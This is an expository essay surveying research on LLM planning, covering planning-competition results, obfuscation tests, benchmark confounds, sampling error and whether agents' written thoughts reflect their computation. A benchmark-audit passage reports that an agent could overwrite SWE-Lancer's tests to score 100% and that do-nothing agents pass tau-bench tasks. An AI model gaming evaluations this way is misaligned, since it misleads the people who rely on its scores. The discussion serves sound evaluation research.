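Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the solutions. The domains are Blocksworld, Sokoban, Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies), Floortile (painting floor tiles with robots), Miconic (running a lift), Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers), Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) and Transport (delivering packages). The problems are much larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

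Each model had one attempt per problem to write a complete plan without tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the result. Any valid plan counted, however long. The models were compared with three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the competition.

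The table shows how many problems the best planner and three of the models solved, out of 45 in each domain. "Renamed" means that random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | 19 | 3 |
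| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 33 | 28 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 27 | 14 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 38 | 34 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 16 | 9 |
| All 360 problems | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 | 157 | 93 |

DecStar solved 227 problems and LAMA 204, so GPT-5 was level with LAMA and Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of all three planners. Of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none when the names were random strings. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains the jump to GPT-5.

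Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure than its lead over older models, so "rival", the word in the title, describes the results better than "surpass". Gemini solved 45 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and 34 fewer in the other four, so a different choice of domains could easily have reversed the order. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would have solved 253 problems. With only one attempt per problem, chance also plays some part. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random strings than with meaningful names, a difference that the renaming is very unlikely to have caused.

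The models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner picked up on the way can tighten only one nut. A worker who arrives with too few spanners can't go back for more. Wang and colleagues expect a greedy policy to fall into this kind of trap, since walking on always brings the worker closer to the gate. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems. They could have done this without simulating the alternatives, because the simple rule of picking up every spanner is enough. Some thought about later consequences is needed to discover that rule, but not to apply it.

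Sokoban has no rule that simple, and a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out. The planners kept a clear lead in Sokoban and Rovers.

Several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the lift. Guo and colleagues had found accuracy below 10% after 50 exact operations, but that evidently isn't a general limit. A lift plan probably repeats the same few steps for each passenger, but the model still has to keep track of who has arrived.

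### Why the prompt matters

The prompt contains the PDDL rules of the domain, the problem, a short checklist and two solved examples. The examples come from Gripper and Logistics, neither of which is among the eight test domains, so the model has no matching solution to adapt. Every problem in this study therefore resembles the condition in which Bhambri and colleagues showed their agents only examples of the wrong task type. Their agents nearly always failed in that condition.

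The study also avoids the main weakness of that earlier test, because its rules list every action and no model has to guess a command. This makes it a fairer test of transfer, but the two results now differ in the information the models received as well as in the models themselves. Some older models might have managed with mismatched examples if they had been given the rules. GPT-4.1 solved only 20 problems, which suggests that the older models would still have solved few.

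The Logistics example may have helped with Transport, which is also about delivering packages, but it can't explain the perfect score on spanners or the 44 out of 45 on sandwiches.

Even with this prompt, the model could be recalling strategies from training. The problems are new, but the domains are public, and textbooks and code repositories describe strategies for several of them. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts all the blocks on the table and then builds the required stacks. Stechly and colleagues had to write this procedure into the prompt for GPT-4, but Gemini used it without being given it and applied it to far more blocks. That is an impressive change, but the procedure works for every Blocksworld problem, so a model that has learned it doesn't have to search for a plan.

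### What obfuscation shows

Obfuscation replaces the names in a problem with random strings and is meant to make recall harder. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% when every predicate had a new name. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. Since the shortest solutions were the same throughout, the loss must come from the names.

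In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, the renaming hurt stronger models less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems after it, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. With random strings for names, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three problems of Scorpion Maidu's total. It wrote considerably more reasoning on these problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

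Random names do not hide a problem's structure, however, and Gemini's reasoning shows that it often identified the original domain. For example, it inferred that a grid with an agent pushing things had to be Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and could then have used prior information about them. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

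Corrêa and colleagues reply that Gemini did almost as well after the renaming in the domains it failed to recognise, where it solved four fewer problems in Childsnack and one fewer in each of the other three. Its total fell by seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it recognised, so recognition brought no visible advantage.

The reply depends on the visible reasoning being complete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related model and note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini's public interface provides only a summary of its reasoning. The model could therefore have recognised Spanner without this appearing in the summary. Even so, by far the simplest explanation for 44 correct Spanner plans in meaningless symbols is that the model worked from the rules it was given.

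Results on PlanBench itself are less consistent. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help, while the newer GPT-5.4 solved 33%. On an obfuscated version of Logistics, the scores were 97.5% and 7.3%. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model than GPT-5.4, averaged about 77% over four PlanBench tasks, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect its settings more than its abilities. The paper also used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers, which is less reliable than using VAL. When GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate varied by 6.8 points on average, which makes small differences meaningless but is far too little to explain the gap between the models.

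### Efficient plans and the length of the reasoning

A valid plan may be needlessly long. Bohnet and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, therefore tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. In most of their Blocksworld problems, the blocks needed for the goal stand in separate towers. If depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and there are n goal blocks, the shortest plan has

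2 × (sum of all depths) + 2 × (n − 1)

steps. Moving each covering block to the table takes two steps, and so does placing every goal block except the lowest. In one problem, the model has to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA failed or produced longer plans beyond about 25 goal blocks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems. Both planners had only 60 seconds, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The prompt also included a solved Blocksworld example, but its six-step plan for four blocks gives little help with a hundred blocks.

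The researchers removed the familiar setting by rewriting the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with blocks as nodes and "detach" and "attach" in place of "unstack" and "stack". Gemini still found shortest plans for many of these problems, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150.

Their conclusion that successful plans are almost always the shortest possible doesn't fit all of their figures. In the set with growing numbers of goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 21%. When two goal blocks shared a tower, which made the order of moves matter more, it solved about as many but found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its typical plan was 25% to 35% too long. Gemini was evidently good at a procedure that suits independent towers but less good at adapting it when parts of the goal interfere with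 each other. The same kind of interference makes the three-block problem with C on A hard.

The amount of reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's length, at about 47 tokens per step. Bohnet and colleagues see this as evidence that the model simulates the problem one step at a time. But a model that drafts its plan once or twice before answering would also use a constant number of tokens per step, and one that compared many alternatives would probably use more per step as the problems grew. The constant rate therefore points to careful execution of a known method rather than to search. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out "repetitive pattern application".

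Kambhampati and colleagues are sceptical of any argument based on the length of a model's reasoning. In one of their group's experiments, a small model trained on records of maze searches had to cross an empty grid, where the route is obvious. It often wrote extremely long text and still failed. The length reflected the problem's unfamiliarity rather than its difficulty. The extra tokens Gemini uses on renamed problems might also reflect unfamiliarity.

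### Cost and guarantees

A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves these problems within seconds. Corrêa and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and that language models use orders of magnitude more energy even when they solve the same number of problems. In 2024, Fast Downward solved every PlanBench problem in about 0.12 seconds, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld and cost 42 dollars per 100 problems.

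Slowness and expense are strong reasons not to use a language model where a PDDL description already exists, but they have little bearing on whether the model plans.

A more important limitation is that language models don't guarantee valid plans. A classical planner is sound, so any plan it returns is valid, and it returns nothing if it runs out of time. A language model may present a wrong plan in the same way as a right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without VAL a user would have had no simple way to tell which ones. Adding an external verifier at run time solves this, but the guarantee then comes from the combined system rather than from the model alone.

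*LeanPlan* (2026), a newer study by Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, avoids both objections by not asking the model to find plans itself. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, wrote a heuristic for each domain, a small program that estimates how many steps remain. A conventional search program then used the estimates to find a plan. The search is certain to return a shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates, so the model also had to prove that each heuristic never does, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs.

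The lift domain has a simple example. Let W be the number of passengers still waiting, R the number on board, and F the number of other floors where the lift has to stop. The heuristic is

2W + R + F,

because a waiting passenger must get on and off, a passenger on board must only get off, and the lift must visit each of those floors. With three people waiting, two on board and four floors to visit, at least 12 steps remain. No single action can lower the estimate by more than one, so it never exceeds the true number.

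The model produced a heuristic with a correct proof for each of the 13 domains. With these heuristics, the search found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner of this type. In three domains unpublished before the experiment, it solved 67 of 270 problems, compared with 51 for Scorpion. The model produces the heuristic once per domain, and the planner then runs without calling it again.

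The unpublished domains are valuable because no model could have learned strategies for them in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol must have worked out from the rules which actions every solution requires, a task much like answering the landmark questions that Huang and colleagues found difficult for smaller models. But it did so with repeated feedback from Lean and the planner, and it never had to produce a plan itself. The result is good evidence that a current model can analyse an unfamiliar planning domain, but only indirect evidence that it can plan in one without help.

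### Has training compiled a verifier into the model?

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that reasoning models give better answers, but explain the improvement differently. The group has long recommended pairing a language model with a verifier, so that the model proposes solutions and the verifier rejects the bad ones. In their account, reasoning models move this check into training, where a verifier tests the model's attempts and the model learns to propose solutions that would pass. They call this "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

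If they are right, a reasoning model should do well on the kinds of problems it trained on and may do poorly on others. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a very small model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 solved problems from ten planning domains. It then solved 82.9% of new problems from the same domains but none of 500 problems from two other domains.

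The researchers also trained a version using rewards from VAL. A valid plan earned 1 point, an executable plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, a plan with an impossible action lost 0.1, and unreadable output earned 0. With these rewards, the model reached its best performance on familiar domains in about half the training, but it still solved no problems in the two new domains. Training with a verifier can evidently produce a skill that doesn't transfer beyond the training domains.

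This doesn't show that the same has happened in much larger models. That model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained only on planning problems, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. A narrow skill of this kind would not easily explain Gemini's results with random names, in domains it apparently didn't recognise.

The objection is also more about where the ability came from than whether it exists. VAL checks only whether a plan works. By that standard, a model that has learned a verifier's judgement and writes valid plans for new problems is planning, just as a policy with accurate estimates of long-term value makes good decisions without lookahead. The critics' account does cast doubt on the stronger claim that the model compares possible futures before committing to a plan, and none of these experiments settles whether it does.

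Corrêa and colleagues could test the objection more directly by asking the models to write complete plans in unpublished domains. They and their co-authors created three such domains for LeanPlan. If Gemini or GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many problems there as in the competition domains, recall and narrow training would both be much less plausible explanations.

### From complete plans to agents

Each of these problems comes with a full description of the starting state and of what every action does. The model can think for as long as its token limit allows, then answers once. A ReAct agent in ALFWorld, by contrast, has to find out where things are as it acts. Skill at fully described problems should help with tasks like ALFWorld's, for instance in ordering subgoals, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test this.

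They also did not use ReAct prompting. The examples in their prompt contain plans but no thoughts, and the models reason because they were trained to. Their results therefore undermine the broader claim that language models can't plan, but they don't support the method that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. DeepSeek-R1 wrote valid plans for 157 of the competition problems, but when Li and colleagues ran it as a ReAct agent in ALFWorld, it kept producing commands that the game did not recognise.

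## What a fair test of planning has to control

An agent's score depends on the model, the prompt, the program that runs its commands and the rule that decides whether the agent succeeded. A tester has to rule out other explanations before attributing a score to planning, preferably by changing one part of the set-up at a time.

### Familiar examples and familiar problems

A tester can check whether an agent is imitating its prompt examples by taking the examples from another task type, as Bhambri and colleagues did, and listing every command in the prompt, which they did not do. The test also needs an Act-only condition, without thoughts, for each kind of example. If thoughts add 15 points when the examples match the task and nothing when they don't, the thoughts mainly help the model follow a template. If they add 15 points in both cases, following a template can't explain the gain.

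Bhambri and colleagues tested Act-only with matching examples but not with mismatched ones. The single-digit scores of ReAct agents with mismatched examples therefore show how much those agents depend on the examples, but not whether agents without thoughts depend on them less. In an appendix, Bhambri and colleagues also compared success with a numerical measure of how similar the example's wording is to the new task's. This measure is finer than a division into matching and mismatched, but two tasks can have similar wording and still need different steps.

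The model may also have seen the test problems in training. The usual remedy is to generate new ones, as Corrêa and colleagues did, and to replace the names in them as a further check. ComtradeBench, a test of data collection, generates its data from a task number and a random seed, so it can produce unlimited new problems with known answers. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who maintain ComtradeBench, point out in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) that a model could still have learned the templates behind the problems. Agents with web access may also find a benchmark's answers online during the test.

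### Extra computation

A ReAct agent generates more text per action than an Act-only agent, and the additional computation could help regardless of what the text says. A fair test therefore lets both agents use the same number of tokens.

In an experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a model solved 11 of 15 hard coding tasks in a single attempt, 14 when a second call reviewed its code, and 13 when it only reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning therefore achieved two thirds of the gain that one might have credited to the review, although it used 1.57 times as many tokens as the review did.

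Systems given equal thinking budgets can still do different amounts of computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches the thinking budget requested from the model, because the token counts reported afterwards were unreliable. In one set of results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a sequence of agents beat a single agent by 46% to 33% with a budget of 100 tokens, while the single agent led by 55% to 51% with a budget of 1,000. With the smaller budget, the sequence of agents wrote 527 visible words on average, compared with 138 for the single agent.

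Placebo thoughts are another possible control if they are as long as the thoughts they replace. The stock phrase about taking a deep breath was much shorter than the original lists of places to search. Thoughts copied from an unrelated game would be a better match.

Step limits can also distort a comparison. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use test with a 20-step limit, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps in 89.2% of rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 0.5%. If thoughts count as steps, a ReAct agent gets fewer actions than an Act-only agent, so the tester should count only the actions that reach the environment.

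### Output format and the surrounding program

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a 0% success rate over many trials as a warning that the task or the grader is broken. GPT-4o's zero in ALFWorld is a good example, since the model kept adding explanations to its commands. A tolerant parser, which picks the command out of a longer answer, would have separated this problem from poor planning.

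A test can instead have the model choose from a fixed list of actions, but the list must not reveal too much. A list of command forms, such as "put [object] in/on [place]", gives the model only the vocabulary. If the list contains only the actions that are currently possible, part of the planning is already done, because the model no longer has to check preconditions.

In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download every page of a mock trade database, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records. Zhang and colleagues found that in the original version, the surrounding program did nearly all of this work. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

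The scoring was also faulty because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report, but not whether the records were correct. Invented records earned the same 0.987 out of 1 as correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues repaired only the scoring, the models still tied because the program was still doing the task for them. After they repaired both faults, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

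In the original ReAct experiments, the surrounding program picked examples of the right task type, so the model never had to recognise the type itself. The prompt with six examples, one for each type, leaves that to the model, though a tester should also vary the position of the matching example.

### Sampling error

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it includes too few tasks. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

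1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 60 tasks and a success rate of 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/60) = 0.127, or about 13 points either side. For the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, it is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

Claude 3 Opus solved 56.6% of 60 ALFWorld games with ReAct and 50% with the thoughts moved to the start. That difference of 7 points is within its margin of 18, so it is too small to show that either prompt works better. GPT-4-0613 solved 70.0% with Act-only and 26.7% with ReAct, a difference of 43 points, which is far larger than its margin of 16. The table applies the formula to these and other comparisons from the study by Bhambri and colleagues.

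| Model | Games | ReAct compared with | ReAct's lead (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | Thoughts at start | 7 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | Act-only | 13 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | Placebo | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 60 | Act-only | −43 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | Act-only | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | Act-only | −7 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | Thoughts at start | −19 | 11 |

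Only one of the four comparisons with Act-only exceeds its margin. The study is therefore good evidence that thoughts harmed GPT-4-0613, but it doesn't show whether they helped or harmed the other three models. Claude's drop with placebo thoughts also exceeds its margin, which supports the view that the content of the thoughts mattered for Claude. Some caution is still necessary, because the study changes the ReAct prompt in twelve ways for up to five models. Among about 60 comparisons, about three would exceed their margins by chance even if none of the changes had an effect.

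The original ReAct results pass this test because both leads are larger than their margins of error. ReAct led by 26 points on 134 ALFWorld games, with a margin of error of 11 points, and by 10 points on 500 WebShop instructions, with a margin of error of 6 points.

These margins treat the two sets of games as separate samples. If both agents played the same games, a tester can do better with a paired test, which counts the games that only one of them solved. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends such tests. But even a paired test could not show a clear difference between Claude's 34 and 30 solved games. In the most favourable case, the two runs differ on only four games and ReAct wins all four. If the agents were equally good, one of them would win all four by chance one time in eight. A paired test might give a clear result for ReAct's lead over Act-only on Claude, but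 it would need the result of each game.

### The intervals in the published study

The 95% intervals in Bhambri and colleagues' appendix do not fit the reported numbers of tasks. They all correspond to about 100 tasks, perhaps because somebody treated the percentages as counts out of 100. Here are four of them, all for prompts with the thoughts at the start, alongside intervals recomputed from the stated numbers of tasks.

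| Model and benchmark | Tasks | Success (%) | Printed interval | Recomputed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, ALFWorld | 60 | 50 | 40.2–59.8 | 37.3–62.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ALFWorld | 134 | 46.6 | 36.8–56.4 | 38.2–55.0 |
| GPT-4-0613, WebShop | 50 | 8 | 2.7–13.3 | 0.5–15.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct, WebShop | 500 | 7.52 | 2.4–12.7 | 5.2–9.8 |

The printed intervals are too narrow for the smaller samples and too wide for the larger ones. The formula also fails when no games are solved. GPT-4-0314 with two mismatched examples solved none of 60 games, and its printed interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the true rate were known exactly. A Wilson interval, which handles such cases better, runs from 0 to 6%. These errors don't change the study's largest effects, but they make the modest effects measured on 60 games look more reliable than they are.

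A tester needs about 390 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between success rates near 50%, if the samples are separate. ALFWorld has only 134 unseen games, though repeated runs and paired comparisons can make up for some of the shortage. *DeltaScience* (2026) used 65 scientific tasks, with five runs of each and a paired analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its sibling model Sol, with an interval from 0.0 to 10.5. The benchmark also gives partial credit, which makes its scores less noisy than a count of successes.

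### Repeated runs and lucky prompts

The same agent can get different results on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times in each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Always choosing the most probable continuation, as both ReAct studies did, did not remove this variation, because small numerical differences in the hardware and software can still change a word, after which the runs diverge. For one agent, this method also lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

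More runs on the same tasks cannot show that a result holds for other kinds of task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), one coding agent led another by 4.1 points on 128 tasks. The lead was 2.9 standard deviations above the noise between runs, so it was very probably real on those tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 software projects, and with the projects treated as the sample, the lead no longer met the study's standard of proof. Similarly, ALFWorld's 134 games cover only six task types, so their results can be fairly precise for those types but provide little evidence about others.

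The same study gives a figure for how much selecting the best result inflates a score. When it screened five equally good variants against a baseline, the highest-scoring one appeared 2.4 points ahead on average, purely because it was selected for its score. The ReAct paper's headline scores are the best of six runs. A fairer report would give the average over all the prompts, or choose the prompt on one set of games and test it on another.

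### Audits of agent benchmarks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist based on two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. The checklist also helped improve another benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests security.

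| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing passes tasks that are deliberately impossible | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% is possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
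| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A certain command in a log counts as a successful attack | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The scorer ignores wrong additions to an answer and accepts some empty ones | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks (using a computer) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Scores 28 points too low for one agent |

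On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem immediately. For ALFWorld, a more useful baseline would be a script that opens every cabinet in turn and then follows a fixed sequence of steps for the task type. If that script solved most of the games, a high score on ALFWorld would be poor evidence of planning.

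Scorers also mark correct work as failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in 7 the task was broken. One WebArena run was marked as a failure even though the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations it had to find. The rate of wrong verdicts was 21.7% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena, which checks the records in a business database. Dong and colleagues did not review runs marked as successes, so their figures don't show whether the scores are too low overall.

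Even when ReAct and Act-only are graded by the same scorer, scoring errors distort the comparison if they affect one agent more than the other. For example, a scorer that rejects wordy answers penalises ReAct, because the thoughts in its prompt examples encourage wordiness.

A program such as VAL avoids most of these problems, as long as its description of the task is correct. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes cases where the reference answer and the check on it contained the same error, so replaying the answer did not reveal it.

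### Scoring outcomes and scoring decisions

A correct final score still doesn't identify the decision that caused a failure. An agent may have chosen a poor plan, or chosen a good one and mistyped a command. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, therefore score plans and individual decisions without running them. Their benchmark has 4,209 cases in five settings:

- 1,109 ask for a complete plan, including the tool calls, before the model has seen any results.
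- 900 supply part of a correct record, with the results so far, and ask for the next one to three actions.
- 1,500 add irrelevant tools to tasks of these two kinds.
- 300 have a tool return an error and offer a substitute.
- 400 are impossible, and the model should refuse them.

A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each answer with a reference solution and checks for six kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal (E1), stopping too early or leaving out part of the task (E2), violating a constraint (E3), faulty logic such as a missing prerequisite (E4), misusing a tool (E5), and inventing facts or tools (E6). An answer may have several errors and counts as correct only if it has none.

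| Model | Complete plans correct (%) | Next actions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 38.8 |

All 12 models did better at choosing next actions than at writing complete plans, and the gap was much larger for the weaker models. This fits the view that good local choices don't add up to a plan. Irrelevant tools also hurt complete plans more, lowering GPT-5's score from 77.3% to 55.4%, compared with 85.3% to 78.7% for next actions. GPT-4o's most common error was violating a constraint in complete plans (43.7%) and faulty logic in next actions (31.3%).

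The two columns do not measure quite the same thing, though. If GPT-5 got each step of a 12-step plan right 77.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a flawless plan only about 5% of the time, yet it managed 74.5%. Errors probably cluster in the harder tasks. The judge is also stricter about single steps, where even a vague parameter counts as an error, while a complete plan is judged mainly on whether it would work. Finally, a model choosing the next action is always given a correct record of the earlier steps, so unlike a ReAct agent, it never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

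The judge agreed with human reviewers on 92.2% of 720 answers, but on only 80.8% when it had no reference solution. The share of answers it marked correct was 8.3 percentage points higher than the human reviewers' share for InternVL3.5-30B and 1.7 points lower for GPT-5. These errors are too small to explain the differences in the table, but they could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

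Sun and colleagues also tested whether better plans lead to better results by running three models on 200 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. Writing a plan before acting improved the results in five of six comparisons, usually slightly. In another condition, Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plan and the model revised it once. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, this raised the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct from 35% to 65.5%, but its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Since Gemini 3 Pro is also the benchmark's main judge, the revised plans may fit its standards better than they fit the task. A fair test therefore needs to score the model's decisions, to locate the fault, as well as the outcome, to confirm that correcting the fault helps.

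| Claim | Confound | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts improve decisions | Extra computation | Equal token budgets, or irrelevant thoughts of equal length |
| The skill carries over to new tasks | Matching examples | Examples of other task types, with all commands listed |
| The model works out the solution | Memorised problems | Newly generated problems with random names |
| The model cannot plan | Wrong output format | A tolerant parser or a list of command forms |
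| The model makes the decisions | Work done by the surrounding program | A script without a language model as a baseline |
| One prompt beats another | Chance or a lucky prompt | Averages over prompts and runs, with a margin for the difference |
| The agent completed the task | Faulty scoring | Validation by program, a do-nothing agent and a review of sample verdicts |

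## Whether the written thoughts change the actions

In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent that has picked up a dirty knife may go to the sink after writing that it now has to wash the knife there. People often confuse three claims about a thought like this.

The claim that an agent's written thoughts matter can mean three things. The first is that agents succeed more often when they write thoughts. This could be true even if the words were irrelevant and the model only benefited from the extra computation. The second is that the content matters, so a different sentence of the same length would have led to different actions. The third is that the thought accurately describes the computation behind the action. A thought can influence an action without accurately describing how the model chose it. For instance, the model might have favoured going to the sink before it wrote anything, because an example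 in its prompt goes to the sink at the same point. The written reason would then be a plausible story, though writing it would also make that action more likely.

When Bhambri and colleagues replaced the thoughts in ReAct's examples with a stock phrase, the effect differed between models. Later experiments removed thoughts, changed their subject or tracked their influence inside the model.

### Interleaved thinking with and without earlier thoughts

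Interleaved thinking is the trained counterpart of ReAct, in which a reasoning model thinks between tool calls. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the AI company MiniMax, writes such a run as

(r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …),

where r_t is the thought before action a_t, and o_t is what the tool returns. Developers have to decide what happens to old thoughts. After each step, the history that the model reads next can grow by the thought, the action and the result, or by the action and the result alone. If the thoughts are missing, the model still thinks before every action, but it can't read what it thought earlier.

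Many developers dropped the thoughts without meaning to, because a widely used programming interface had no way to send them back to the model. MiniMax (2025) published these scores for its M2 model to persuade them to keep the thoughts:

| Benchmark | Earlier thoughts kept | Earlier thoughts dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
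| GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Even if τ²-bench had only 50 tasks, the gap there would exceed the 16-point margin of error. The gap in software repair could easily be due to chance, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent differed by at least that much. These scores support the technical report's claim of particularly large gains in deep search, but not its similar claim about software engineering.

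Earlier thoughts evidently affected what M2 did later, but it's less clear that their content was responsible. MiniMax had trained M2 on runs with all the thoughts in place, so a history without them is unlike its training data, and that mismatch may explain some of the drop in performance. Training a second version on histories without thoughts would separate the two explanations.

Models don't always need their old thoughts, either. When testing a later model, M2.7, on BrowseComp, MiniMax deleted all earlier replies and tool results whenever the text filled more than 30% of the model's context. M2.7 still scored 77.8. Search agents may recover from such deletions more easily because they can look things up again.

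In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to solve problems by thinking, running code and reading the output in turn. Keeping the earlier thoughts improved the model's results on all seven benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. The model tried each problem eight times, so it gave 72 correct answers out of 240 instead of 62. That is too little data to measure the size of the effect, but an improvement on all seven benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance.

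The researchers also trained a version that used the same tools without writing any thoughts. On AIME 2024, it scored 15.0%, compared with 38.3% for a version trained to think. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the two scored 43.1% and 44.8%. When the researchers tightly limited the length of the thoughts, the thinking version sometimes did worse than the one without thoughts, especially on hard problems, because its reasoning was shallow or broke off in the middle.

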